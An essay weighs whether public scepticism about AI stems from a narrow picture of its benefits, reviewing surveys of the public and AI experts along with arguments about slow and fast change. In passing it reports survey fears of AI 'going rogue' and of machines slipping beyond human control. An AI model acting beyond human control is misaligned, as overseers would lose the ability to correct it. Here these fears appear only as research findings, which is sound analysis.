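# Does scepticism about AI come from a failure to imagine its benefits?

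## What is meant by a failure of imagination about AI?

Many people distrust artificial intelligence (AI). Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favourable toward AI after two years of becoming more favourable. Commentators offer several explanations, one of which is that people are wary of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work) partly because they cannot picture what they would gain from it. On this view, they think of better medicine and faster work but overlook much longer lives, new mental capacities or a life in which nobody has to earn a living. The imagination thesis is the claim that a narrow picture of AI's benefits causes a substantial part of the scepticism about it.

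Suppose a bus driver hears the word "AI" on the news. He thinks of benefits such as cancer drugs and quicker emails, and of harms such as lost jobs, including his own, and some vaguer disaster. He compares the two and decides that AI development should slow down. Many Americans reach a similar conclusion. CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found people hopeful about AI in science, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing development without stopping it. Those answers don't show how the respondents reached their views. But if the imagination thesis is right, the driver's reasoning is sound and his mistake is to imagine benefits that are far too small.

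### Clarke's two failures

The phrase comes from the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who titled two chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962) "Hazards of Prophecy". Clarke had collected cases in which competent people declared something impossible and were proved wrong, sometimes within a few years. He blamed these mistakes on two faults.

A failure of nerve happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts and still cannot see the conclusion they point to. Clarke's best example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. Newcomb overlooked that the means already existed, and at about the same time the Wright brothers were mounting a petrol engine on wings. Clarke is careful not to accuse him of lacking imagination, because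 Newcomb allowed that some wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make flight practical.

In the companion chapter, Clarke defined a failure of imagination as a case where the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but does not admit that vital, still undiscovered facts might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope later made this possible by identifying chemical elements from the light they give off, and within fifty years of Comte's death almost all of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke thought this the more forgivable fault. He conceded that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, but Comte was wrong to rule out any invention of that kind.

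Both faults concern what is possible, whereas the charge about AI is mostly about what it would be good for. A story Clarke told in an article of about 1970 is closer to that charge. When asked whether the telephone had any use in England, the chief engineer of the British post office replied that the Americans needed it but the British did not, because they had plenty of messenger boys. He did not doubt that telephones worked, but he saw them as a substitute for a service he already had and missed what they would do to business and social life. The charge against AI sceptics is much the same, that they see a quicker way to write emails and miss the larger changes AI could bring.

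Stories like this are weak evidence for a general rule, because Clarke picked cases in which the doubters lost and did not count the inventions that doubters rightly dismissed. His account also gives no reason to expect good surprises rather than bad ones. One of his main examples of the unimaginable is the atomic bomb. A scientist of 1890, told that bringing two pieces of uranium together would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal, would have called it magic. Somebody with a poor imagination may therefore underrate AI's dangers as badly as its benefits. A rich imagination can also be unreliable. The article of about 1970 contains a fair sketch of online news and a global electronic library, but it also includes whale ranches, the disappearance of great cities and intelligent chimpanzees bred to do housework.

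The physicist J. D. Bernal described the habit behind this failure in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). People take the present so much for granted, he wrote, that they cannot tell the accidental features of their own society from the fixed conditions of the universe. He also warned of the opposite danger, letting wishes guide the forecast, which he thought did the most damage to forecasts of the near future. This second warning applies to anyone who accuses the public of narrow imagination while expecting advanced AI within a few years.

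### Four claims in one

The imagination thesis sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four, and each could be false while some of the others were true:

1. **Narrowness.** People's picture of AI's benefits extends little beyond medicine, productivity and convenience.
2. **Wider benefits.** Advanced AI could in fact bring gains well beyond these.
3. **Cause.** The narrow picture produces a substantial part of the scepticism.
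4. **Remedy.** A wider picture would reduce the scepticism, or ought to.

Surveys and interviews can test fairly directly how narrowly people imagine AI's benefits, by asking what good they think it might do. But a person who ticks "medical advances" on a list may have much more in mind than the list allowed. Surveys can't test the claim about wider benefits, because it concerns technology and what makes a life go well. That claim rests on argument and on forecasts that may be wrong.

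Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. Suppose a researcher finds that the people with the thinnest picture of AI's benefits are also the most hostile to it. The thin picture might explain the hostility, but the hostility might equally explain the thin picture, since a person who dislikes AI companies has little reason to imagine the best that could come of their products. A third factor, such as a general distrust of large institutions, might also explain both. The correlation alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Cause could also be false even if narrowness and wider benefits are both true. The bus driver may never have considered living to 150, and may say, when a friend raises it, that he would like that but is still worried about his job.

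The remedy claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that a wider picture of AI's benefits would change people's minds, which experiments can test, or that it ought to, which depends on whether it gives them good reason. The answers can differ, because an attractive but false description of the future might win people over without giving them any such reason, while an accurate one might leave them unmoved even though it justifies more enthusiasm than they feel. Someone who defends the thesis as a piece of psychology needs only the first reading. Someone who thinks the sceptics are making a mistake needs the second, which requires the wider benefits to be real possibilities with a decent chance of coming about.

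### Picturing, expecting and wanting

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish what a person can picture (imagination), what she thinks is likely (expectation) and what she would welcome (evaluation).

In a post-work future, machines do almost all paid work and people need not work to live. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did nearly all the paid work. Ramamurti presents the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* and warns that such a world is not imminent and may never arrive. Respondents could answer without believing it would, so the survey measured how they evaluated this future, not whether they expected it. It hardly measured imagination at all, because the pollsters supplied the scenario in outline, and we don't know how much respondents pictured beyond that. Someone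 who thinks scepticism comes from a failure of imagination can therefore reply that people who rejected this future in the poll rejected only a brief description of it. That reply has some merit, but it applies equally to people who said yes.

A person can imagine a future without expecting it or wanting it. A retired engineer might picture a 200-year lifespan in detail and want it, but be sure it will never happen. An economist might expect paid work to end within twenty years and dread it. Neither lacks imagination, and neither would learn anything new from a vivid description of the future. The thesis describes a sceptic who has not thought of the wider benefits, but would find them credible and want them if he did. How many sceptics fit this description is an empirical question, and someone can accept that most people have a narrow picture of the benefits and still think this group is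 small.

### Three kinds of scepticism

"Scepticism about AI" is no more precise. It covers at least three attitudes.

One kind of scepticism is doubt that AI will work, or work as well as its makers promise. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was referring to this attitude when he wrote that it "cracks me up" to hear people call AI underwhelming. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, quotes him among several executives puzzled by the public's coolness towards AI. In Clarke's terms, this doubt looks more like a failure of nerve than of imagination, at least where evidence of what AI can do is already available.

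Another form of scepticism is doubt that AI will do good, or that it will do good for most people. Harrison Dupré cites a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which about 64 percent of Americans thought it unlikely that the general population would ever see economic benefits from AI. Someone could give that answer and still believe that AI works extremely well and will make a few people very rich. Their doubt is about who will get the money, and a longer list of benefits would not obviously change it.

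Another view is that certain kinds of AI should not be built. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, which is AI far beyond people at nearly all mental work. This can be consistent with the CBS News finding that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, because that poll was about AI development in general. A person can want better chatbots while opposing superintelligence.

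Some of the firmest opponents of building superintelligence think it will work all too well, so they are not sceptical in either of the other senses. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's writers have this worry about very few technologies other than smarter-than-human AI, and that with a lot more time humanity might put itself in a good position to build even that. It would be odd to tell them that they have failed to imagine the upside, because they disagree with the optimists about the danger, and a larger benefit matters to them only if someone survives to enjoy it.

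A poll question about whether people feel favourable or unfavourable toward AI combines all three attitudes in one number. The imagination thesis is most plausible for doubt about whether AI will do good, because that doubt depends most on a person's idea of "good".

### Who accuses whom

The charge of narrow imagination comes most often from people who build AI or study its long-run future. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how radical the benefits of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He does not argue that underestimating the benefits is what makes people sceptical. He does think that fear alone is too weak a motive and that people also need hope, which partly supports the idea that a fuller picture of the benefits is the remedy. He also attributes some of the silence about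 benefits to companies like his own, because an AI firm that talks them up can come across as a propagandist. The small community that does discuss radical futures, he writes, tends to do so in a science-fiction tone that puts most people off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Independent, in an interview about his latest book, that he hoped people would become more "broad-minded" about what they might want from the deep future. Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, argues that societies need visions of utopia as well as efforts to avert apocalypse. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), a conversation with the novelists Ken Liu and Ada Palmer, Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute asks why people keep imagining empire and catastrophe. Researchers have reported something similar from interviews, in which people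 describe bad AI futures more easily and in more detail than good ones. Bostrom, Cave and Erkers want people to have more and better pictures of the future, but they are not quite accusing the public of a mistake about AI. Someone could want the same and still think present-day scepticism entirely justified.

In *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, Samuel McKee (2026) claims that the public would have every reason to be optimistic if it knew what is already possible. McKee, a research scientist and philosopher, is writing about technology as a whole, including AI, robotics, genetic engineering and spaceflight. He blames the humanities for failing to turn discoveries into stories, and he names three causes of the gloom: too few skilled science communicators, large amounts of dystopian news and entertainment, and distrust of science and authority left over from the pandemic. The last of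 these has little to do with imagination, and if it is a major cause, better films will not end the gloom. As evidence, he says the Apollo moon landings drew record numbers of young people into science and engineering. That may be true, but people watched Apollo happen on television, so its effect is poor evidence for what describing something that has not happened yet would do. McKee's claim about "every reason to be optimistic" also concerns what people ought to feel, and he offers no measurement of what they would feel.

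Other writers accuse AI's promoters of lacking imagination. In *Tech Futures*, an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia (2026) says the "AI elites" severely lack it. He argues that they draw on a few films and novels and frame the potential benefits as purely economic, so the future they offer is a worse version of the present. Waite (2026), in *Bright futurism*, also finds Silicon Valley's visions uninspiring. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a milder criticism from inside the field. It observes that visions of the upside have shrunk as AI has drawn nearer, partly because those who expect catastrophe concentrate on preventing it, and partly because people who work on policy avoid grand talk for fear of looking weird. The last reason is similar to the one Amodei gives for his own reticence.

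This counter-charge weakens the imagination thesis. Kherroubi Garcia and Amodei could agree that the public has a narrow picture of AI. But if the companies mostly advertise productivity, the bus driver who thinks of quicker emails has understood the advertisements. It would be strange to call his narrow picture a failure on his part when it reflects what the companies are offering.

The main rival to the imagination thesis is that people can picture the promised future well enough, but either do not want it or would want it but do not expect to share in it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) takes the first view in *Building an unpopular world*, where she interprets recent polls as a rejection of "AI gone right". She thinks such futures seem attractive at a glance, but lose their appeal once people consider what daily life would be like and how much control over their own affairs they would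 have given up. If she is right, helping the bus driver to imagine more would make him more sceptical.

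## What benefits does the public expect from AI?

The imagination thesis and its main rival differ on what people would think of AI's larger benefits if they had them in mind. A simpler question to answer first is which benefits people have in mind now. Researchers have asked this of samples ranging from about three hundred people to more than eighty thousand. The same few benefits come up almost everywhere, but their order changes a good deal depending on how the researchers asked.

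### Choosing from a list

The largest survey of the general public is the Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Respondents picked their top three from a list of 17 hopes for AI. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, at 48 percent, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36 percent. Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23 percent, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* reports the same figure for automating tedious tasks.

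Therapy and relief from loneliness ranked lowest. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US research organisation, found a similar pattern: Americans were fairly open to AI that develops medicines or forecasts the weather, but did not want it involved in religion or matchmaking. This fits poorly with the idea that scepticism comes from a failure to imagine AI's benefits, because companionship from a machine is one of the less conventional benefits, and respondents who were offered it preferred others. But respondents could choose only three benefits, so a low rank is hard to interpret. Somebody who would quite like an AI therapist but wants three other benefits more would give the same answer as somebody who finds the idea repellent.

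The same respondents also went through a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64 percent of them, and 56 percent worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people come to rely on AI until they can no longer think for themselves. Misinformation followed at 52 percent, and AI "going rogue" came last at 27 percent. Anthropic warns against comparing the 64 percent who fear job loss with the 48 percent who hope for cures, because respondents could choose only three hopes but could flag as many harms as they liked, and anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about a harm counted.

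Job loss was the top fear in every state and in both main parties. It worried 54 percent of people who use AI at work every day, compared with 70 percent of people who don't use it at all, although early adopters may have been less worried to begin with.

Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Twenty percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts. So it is fairly common for Americans to hope AI will cure cancer while also fearing for their jobs and distrusting AI companies.

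### Waving a magic wand

Anthropic also ran a much more open study. In December 2025 it invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries in 70 languages. The central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each answer into one main category.

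| What people most wanted | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing routine tasks to AI and doing better work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Self-understanding, emotional support, better health |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, investments, escape from money worries |
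| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate or inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A personal teacher, new skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making games, films, music or books |

About 1 percent had no vision to offer.

Those who wanted societal transformation talked mostly about health care. They hoped for earlier detection of cancer, faster drug discovery and wider access to treatment, often because they had lost a relative or lived through years of wrong diagnoses. Education came next, and respondents in poorer countries especially hoped that AI might make good schooling available to people who can't afford it. Some hoped AI would free people from drudgery or help repair broken institutions.

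Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but their answers changed when the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them. A wish to automate emails, for example, became a wish to spend more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks, and a freelancer in Japan wanted to use less brain power on clients and read more books. Anthropic concludes that most of the positive visions were ultimately about having more time, autonomy and personal connection.

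That conclusion needs some care, because asking people why they want something leads them to name ends rather than means, and nearly everyone who wants quicker emails wants them for some further reason. The second answer isn't necessarily truer than the first. But a survey that recorded only "productivity" would have missed the cooking, so the follow-ups do show how much a one-word answer can leave out.

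The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* interprets the most common answer as something like "give me my life back". The survey's categories don't quite support this, because the largest single group wanted to do better work. The interpretation holds only if you add several smaller groups together. Anthropic's own grouping puts about a third of respondents' visions for AI under making room for life and another quarter under better, more fulfilling work.

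### Narrow or only modest?

The magic wand question measured what people want, so it is only indirect evidence of what they can picture. Someone who wishes for a free evening may have a picture of AI's benefits that leaves out the larger possibilities. But she would give the same answer if she had heard plenty about much longer lives and still wanted the evening more.

The narrow reading has some support. The magic-wand question set no practical limits, so people who asked for help with their calendars could have asked for another hundred years of life. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81 percent said yes, which suggests that most people had wished for something close to what chatbots already do.

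On the other hand, these people were talking to a chatbot about how they use chatbots, and many of them probably took the question to mean "what should the next version do?" The question also said "for you", and a healthy thirty-year-old asked what AI could do for her will think of her inbox before she thinks of Alzheimer's disease. This may partly explain why cures came first in the Public Record but made up only some of the 9.4 percent here. Another possible reason is that each person was counted in only one category.

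Narrow and wider benefits also overlap. An entrepreneur in Honduras imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built the wealth. The table lists this under financial independence, but it is also a private version of life without required work, which is one of the wider benefits. Free time falls into both groups too. A person who wants to leave the office at five wants some of the same things as a philosopher who describes a post-work future, though in very different amounts.

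### In people's own words

Anthropic ran both of these studies, so independent ones are a useful check. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). A quarter of them rated AI's benefits for society as high or very high, while 57 percent said the same of its risks. Pew then asked 687 of those who saw high benefits to give their main reason in their own words. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 41 percent cited efficiency that would free people to use their time better. Another 23 percent said that AI would expand human and technological abilities, for example through faster science and medicine or easier access to information. Respondents gave only their main reason, so those who cited saving time may have had other benefits in mind too. Still, the pattern is close to the one Anthropic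 found among its users.

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to write down their hopes and fears about AI on an interactive website. The sample matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants mentioned better social services, most often medicine, 74 times and relief from repetitive tasks 65 times. The researchers conclude that the public "perceives only a few benefits". This is surprising, because they counted 75 distinct hopes, slightly more than the 71 they found in interviews with a hundred prominent figures in AI. It would be more accurate to say that people's hopes were varied but concentrated on a couple of themes. One of the most unusual hopes quoted was that a "digital mind" could help cure cancer and survive in space.

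An older study gives the best evidence of how easily such answers move. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, recruited 295 Americans and asked them to list tasks for two imaginary technologies. The first, called Tech-X, resembled the chatbots and image generators of the time. The second, Tech-X 10, lay five to ten years in the future, had expert-level knowledge or better, solved problems creatively and could connect to other devices. People came up with about three and a half uses for each, so a more powerful technology didn't give them more ideas. It gave them different ones:

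- Uses aimed at problems of society as a whole rose from 0.3 percent of the ideas to 8.7 percent, or from roughly 3 ideas in a thousand to 87.
- Medical uses rose from 4.9 to 10.5 percent, and research from 3.0 to 8.5 percent.
- Artistic uses, such as making an abstract picture of one's dog, fell from 13.4 to 3.4 percent.

After reading one short paragraph describing a more capable AI, participants went from mentioning uses such as pictures of their dogs to mentioning inequality, climate change and world hunger. This suggests that people in other surveys name narrow benefits at least partly because they are thinking of the AI they know, and that they can imagine larger benefits when told to assume a more powerful technology. However, participants always considered the weaker AI first, so some may have moved on to world hunger because they had run out of everyday ideas.

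Even then, the ideas grew mainly in scale. Ending hunger goes well beyond medicine, productivity and convenience, but it still means solving a problem that everybody already recognises. None of the common themes in the study involved a new mental capacity or a new way of living together. This is partly because participants were asked for tasks that the technology "could assist or automate", rather than for benefits such as living to 150.

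Mun and colleagues also asked what harm would follow if nobody ever developed the use each participant had chosen. In about one in six answers, participants said there would be none. Another participant wrote that without the technology "we won't know what we are missing out on". This expresses the idea that scepticism comes from a failure to imagine AI's benefits, but it came from one respondent out of 295.

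### What people think will happen

People can hope for a cure without expecting one. Two national telephone polls by Quinnipiac University asked US adults whether they expected AI to do more good than harm or more harm than good. The first surveyed 1,562 adults in April 2025, and the second surveyed 1,397 in March 2026.

| Area | 2025: more good / more harm | 2026: more good / more harm |
|---|---|---|
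| Day-to-day life | 38% / 44% | 34% / 55% |
| Education | 32% / 54% | 27% / 64% |
| "Medical advances" | 59% / 24% | not asked |
| "Health care" | not asked | 43% / 45% |

Expectations for daily life and education clearly worsened over the year. Expectations for medicine seem to have fallen sharply, from a lead of 35 points to a deficit of two, but the wording of the question changed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about "medical advances", which brings to mind laboratories and new drugs. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about "health care", which also includes waiting rooms, bills and insurers. In the 2025 poll, 71 percent of Americans said they would not be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. Some of the fall may be a real change in opinion, as in the other two areas, but the new wording makes it impossible to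 tell how much.

The difference in wording is still informative. "Medicine" came first among the hopes in the Public Record and in the study by Moreira and colleagues, and the word covers at least the discovery of new treatments and the routine of being diagnosed, treated and billed. If AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3 percent of respondents to the 2026 poll would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent would want both the AI and a human. Among respondents with household incomes above $200,000, 66 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, compared with 34 percent of those with household incomes below $50,000. The two income groups may imagine the same new treatments but disagree about who will get them.

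*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of a random sample of Swedish adults, about a quarter of whom replied (1,026 people). Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments. Major medical breakthroughs were expected by 82.6 percent, but only 40.3 percent expected a major improvement in people's standard of living, almost the same share as expected a major rise in unemployment (40.9 percent). Only 28.4 percent thought AI would ever produce computers or robots able to do every kind of job as well as humans.

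The last figure matters for the imagination thesis because most of the wider benefits assume advanced AI. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will ever exist has no reason to expect those benefits, even if she can imagine them. Those who did expect human-level machines mostly put them more than twenty years away, but they expected the medical breakthroughs within about ten years.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped the respondents by their answers. Nearly half were optimists, and 42 percent were ambivalent. About four in five of the ambivalent expected medical breakthroughs, but around two thirds or more also expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and machines beyond human control. The two groups differed much less over medicine than over living standards, which 60 percent of the optimists but only 30 percent of the ambivalent expected to improve. Belief in medical progress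 is therefore widespread in Sweden, even among people who worry about AI.

### The options nobody offered

A survey that asks people to choose from a fixed list can't record hopes that aren't on the list, such as living to 150. None of the hopes that Anthropic discusses in its account of the Public Record is that radical. They concern illness, disability, progress in general, convenience and companionship. The most ambitious hopes on the Swedish list were medical breakthroughs and higher living standards, and Quinnipiac offered three areas of ordinary life. When surveys like these find a narrow range of hopes, that is partly because of the options they offered.

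Eileen Yam, a research director at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so pollsters have to design their questions very carefully. People who haven't thought much about a subject rely on cues in the question. The small experiment with Tech-X 10 shows this effect in an open question, and it is likely to be larger in a closed one.

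One older survey did include a radical option. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) presented 1,078 people in the UK with eight short scenarios, including "AI might revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever". Only 19 percent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, compared with 53 percent for the idea that AI might make everyday life easier. This is probably the most direct evidence that people had a narrow picture of AI's benefits, because it measures familiarity rather than preference. But the survey is seven years old, and people can think of an idea without having heard it from anyone.

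When shown the idea, respondents were split. A quarter were excited by it and 21 percent were concerned, while 19 percent thought it likely to come true and 28 percent thought it unlikely. Of the eight scenarios, only this one and easier daily life drew more excitement than concern. The result is hard to interpret because the wording ties living forever to better medicine, and some respondents may have been excited only about the medicine. Respondents were much less keen on a scenario in which AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human, with 8 percent excited and 38 percent concerned.

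People readily give opinions about longer life when AI isn't involved. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 61 percent said they would pause their biological age if they could, although 64 percent would accept a shorter life if it kept them free of physical and mental decline. If long life is missing from people's hopes for AI, they may not connect the two. That would be a smaller problem than being unable to imagine longer life, and presumably easier to fix.

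Anthropic's studies have two further problems. The people in the 80,508 interviews already used Claude and liked it enough to keep using it, and they were willing to spend time talking about it. Their answers show what keen users want, but they don't represent people who avoid AI, whom the imagination thesis is mainly about. The Public Record avoids this because YouGov drew its sample from the general online population.

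The other problem is that a single AI company ran the two largest studies. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) presents them as groundwork for answering public concerns, and the company has an interest in what they show. It is unlikely to have manipulated the numbers, since it published results that are not especially flattering, such as the 15 percent for trust. Its interest is more likely to have influenced the choice of options and categories. Nine categories designed around what people use a chatbot for would hide a rare answer like "let me live to see the year 2300", which Claude might have classified as personal transformation, the same category as better sleep.

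### How far the picture is narrow

Taken literally, the claim that people see little beyond medicine, productivity and convenience is too strong. Nearly one in ten Claude users wanted AI to change society, many others wanted to learn or to become better people, and Americans who had just read about a more capable machine mentioned hunger and climate change. Still, medicine and saved time dominate the answers in both company and independent surveys, and no list of common answers includes much longer lives, new mental capacities or new forms of community. It isn't clear how much of that absence is because people don't think of these benefits and how much is because of the way the surveys ask. To find out, researchers would have to describe advanced AI, let people say in their own words what good it might do, and only then show them the radical options and ask which ones they had already thought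 of.

Enthusiasts seem to expect much the same benefits from AI as everybody else. The people who told Pew about efficiency and medicine were the quarter of Americans who rated AI's benefits highly, and two thirds of the Claude users in Anthropic's interviews had a positive view of AI overall. Many people who think of AI as a source of better drugs and shorter working days are therefore enthusiastic about it. If others expect the same benefits and are still sceptical, something other than a narrow view of those benefits must explain the difference.

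## What benefits do experts expect, and why are some sceptical?

People who build and study AI are, on average, less sceptical about it than everyone else. That is what we would expect if scepticism came from picturing AI's benefits too narrowly, since these experts have spent more time thinking about what it could do. But some of the most prominent experts are among the most frightened people in the debate, and others think AI's larger effects will take decades to arrive.

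### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center asked US adults and AI experts many of the same questions in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, drawn from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 experts between August and October. To find the experts, the researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and contacted those who lived in the United States. The conferences covered policy, business and ethics as well as technical research, so some of these experts may not build AI.

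| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
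| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

Experts and the public differed most over personal benefit and work, although a third of the public said they were unsure whether AI would help or harm them. But in both groups, only around one in ten expected AI to be good for elections, and a majority worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

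This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the imagination thesis were true, but it also fits other explanations. Pew asked whether AI's impact would be positive, not what impact people had in mind. An expert who answered "very positive" might have been thinking of much longer lives or only of better weather forecasts. Experts also differ from the public in ways unrelated to imagination. Someone who earns a living from AI can reasonably expect to benefit from it, while a bus driver can reasonably expect to be harmed. In fact, 62 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, who do similar work, compared with 33 percent of the public.

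The experts also disagreed a good deal among themselves. Among the men, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. That 27-point gap is more than two thirds as large as the gap between experts and the public. Men and women who present at AI conferences may work on different topics, but it's hard to believe that the women know so much less about what AI could do. Views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

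Experts can also misjudge how often other people use AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Pew's Eileen Yam said that nearly 80 percent of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27 percent of US adults said they did. Some adults may use AI without noticing. Yam also said that only 21 percent of the public thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it is, while 36 percent thought people were making it a smaller deal than it is. So most Americans who distrust AI probably don't dismiss it as hype.

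### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

Pew's figures are now two years old, and its experts were a mixed group. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with Anthropic's own staff. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

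Part of this difference may come from experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. The staff have newer tools, more practice and perhaps work that suits AI better. They also chose to join an AI company and have an interest in its success, so their optimism doesn't come only from knowing more.

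A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says it surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model to estimate how fast the US economy would be growing in 2030 if those answers were right. The median was 5.4 percent a year for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. Respondents never stated a growth rate, so these figures depend on the model. But even 5.4 percent is about double the growth Americans are used to, so the typical respondent seems to expect AI to change more than a little.

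Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, although the staff had higher expectations of AI. This fits poorly with the imagination thesis, because if the bus driver came to believe that AI was far more capable than he had thought, he might well become more worried.

The finding is a correlation between people's beliefs, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody's expectations rise. It also doesn't show how people feel about the unemployment they expect. Someone could predict that most jobs will disappear and look forward to a comfortable future without work.

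### Experts who expect slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

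Their argument is that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it benefits anyone, and that each has its own speed limit. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example from software:

1. Researchers develop a new capability, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn to use it, for instance by making simple apps for themselves.
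4. Society adapts, until perhaps everyone has software tailored to their own needs.

Better models speed up the research stage but help much less with the later stages, where people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) mentions air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. It also cites a survey in which the share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. AI may be able to help with diagnosis long before most patients notice any difference.

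Narayanan and Kapoor object to being called AI sceptics, because they expect AI to have profound effects. They are sceptical only by comparison with people who expect superintelligence within a few years. They also say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not count against them, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Most news about AI is therefore not evidence against their main thesis, but they also made some claims about capability, which are easier to check.

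One claim was that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks on which AI can far outperform humans, as it has in chess. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid. Mathematical research is clearly a real-world mental task, and human mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for more than 150 years. One counterexample doesn't disprove the claim that such tasks are relatively few, but the claim looks much less safe than it did in 2025.

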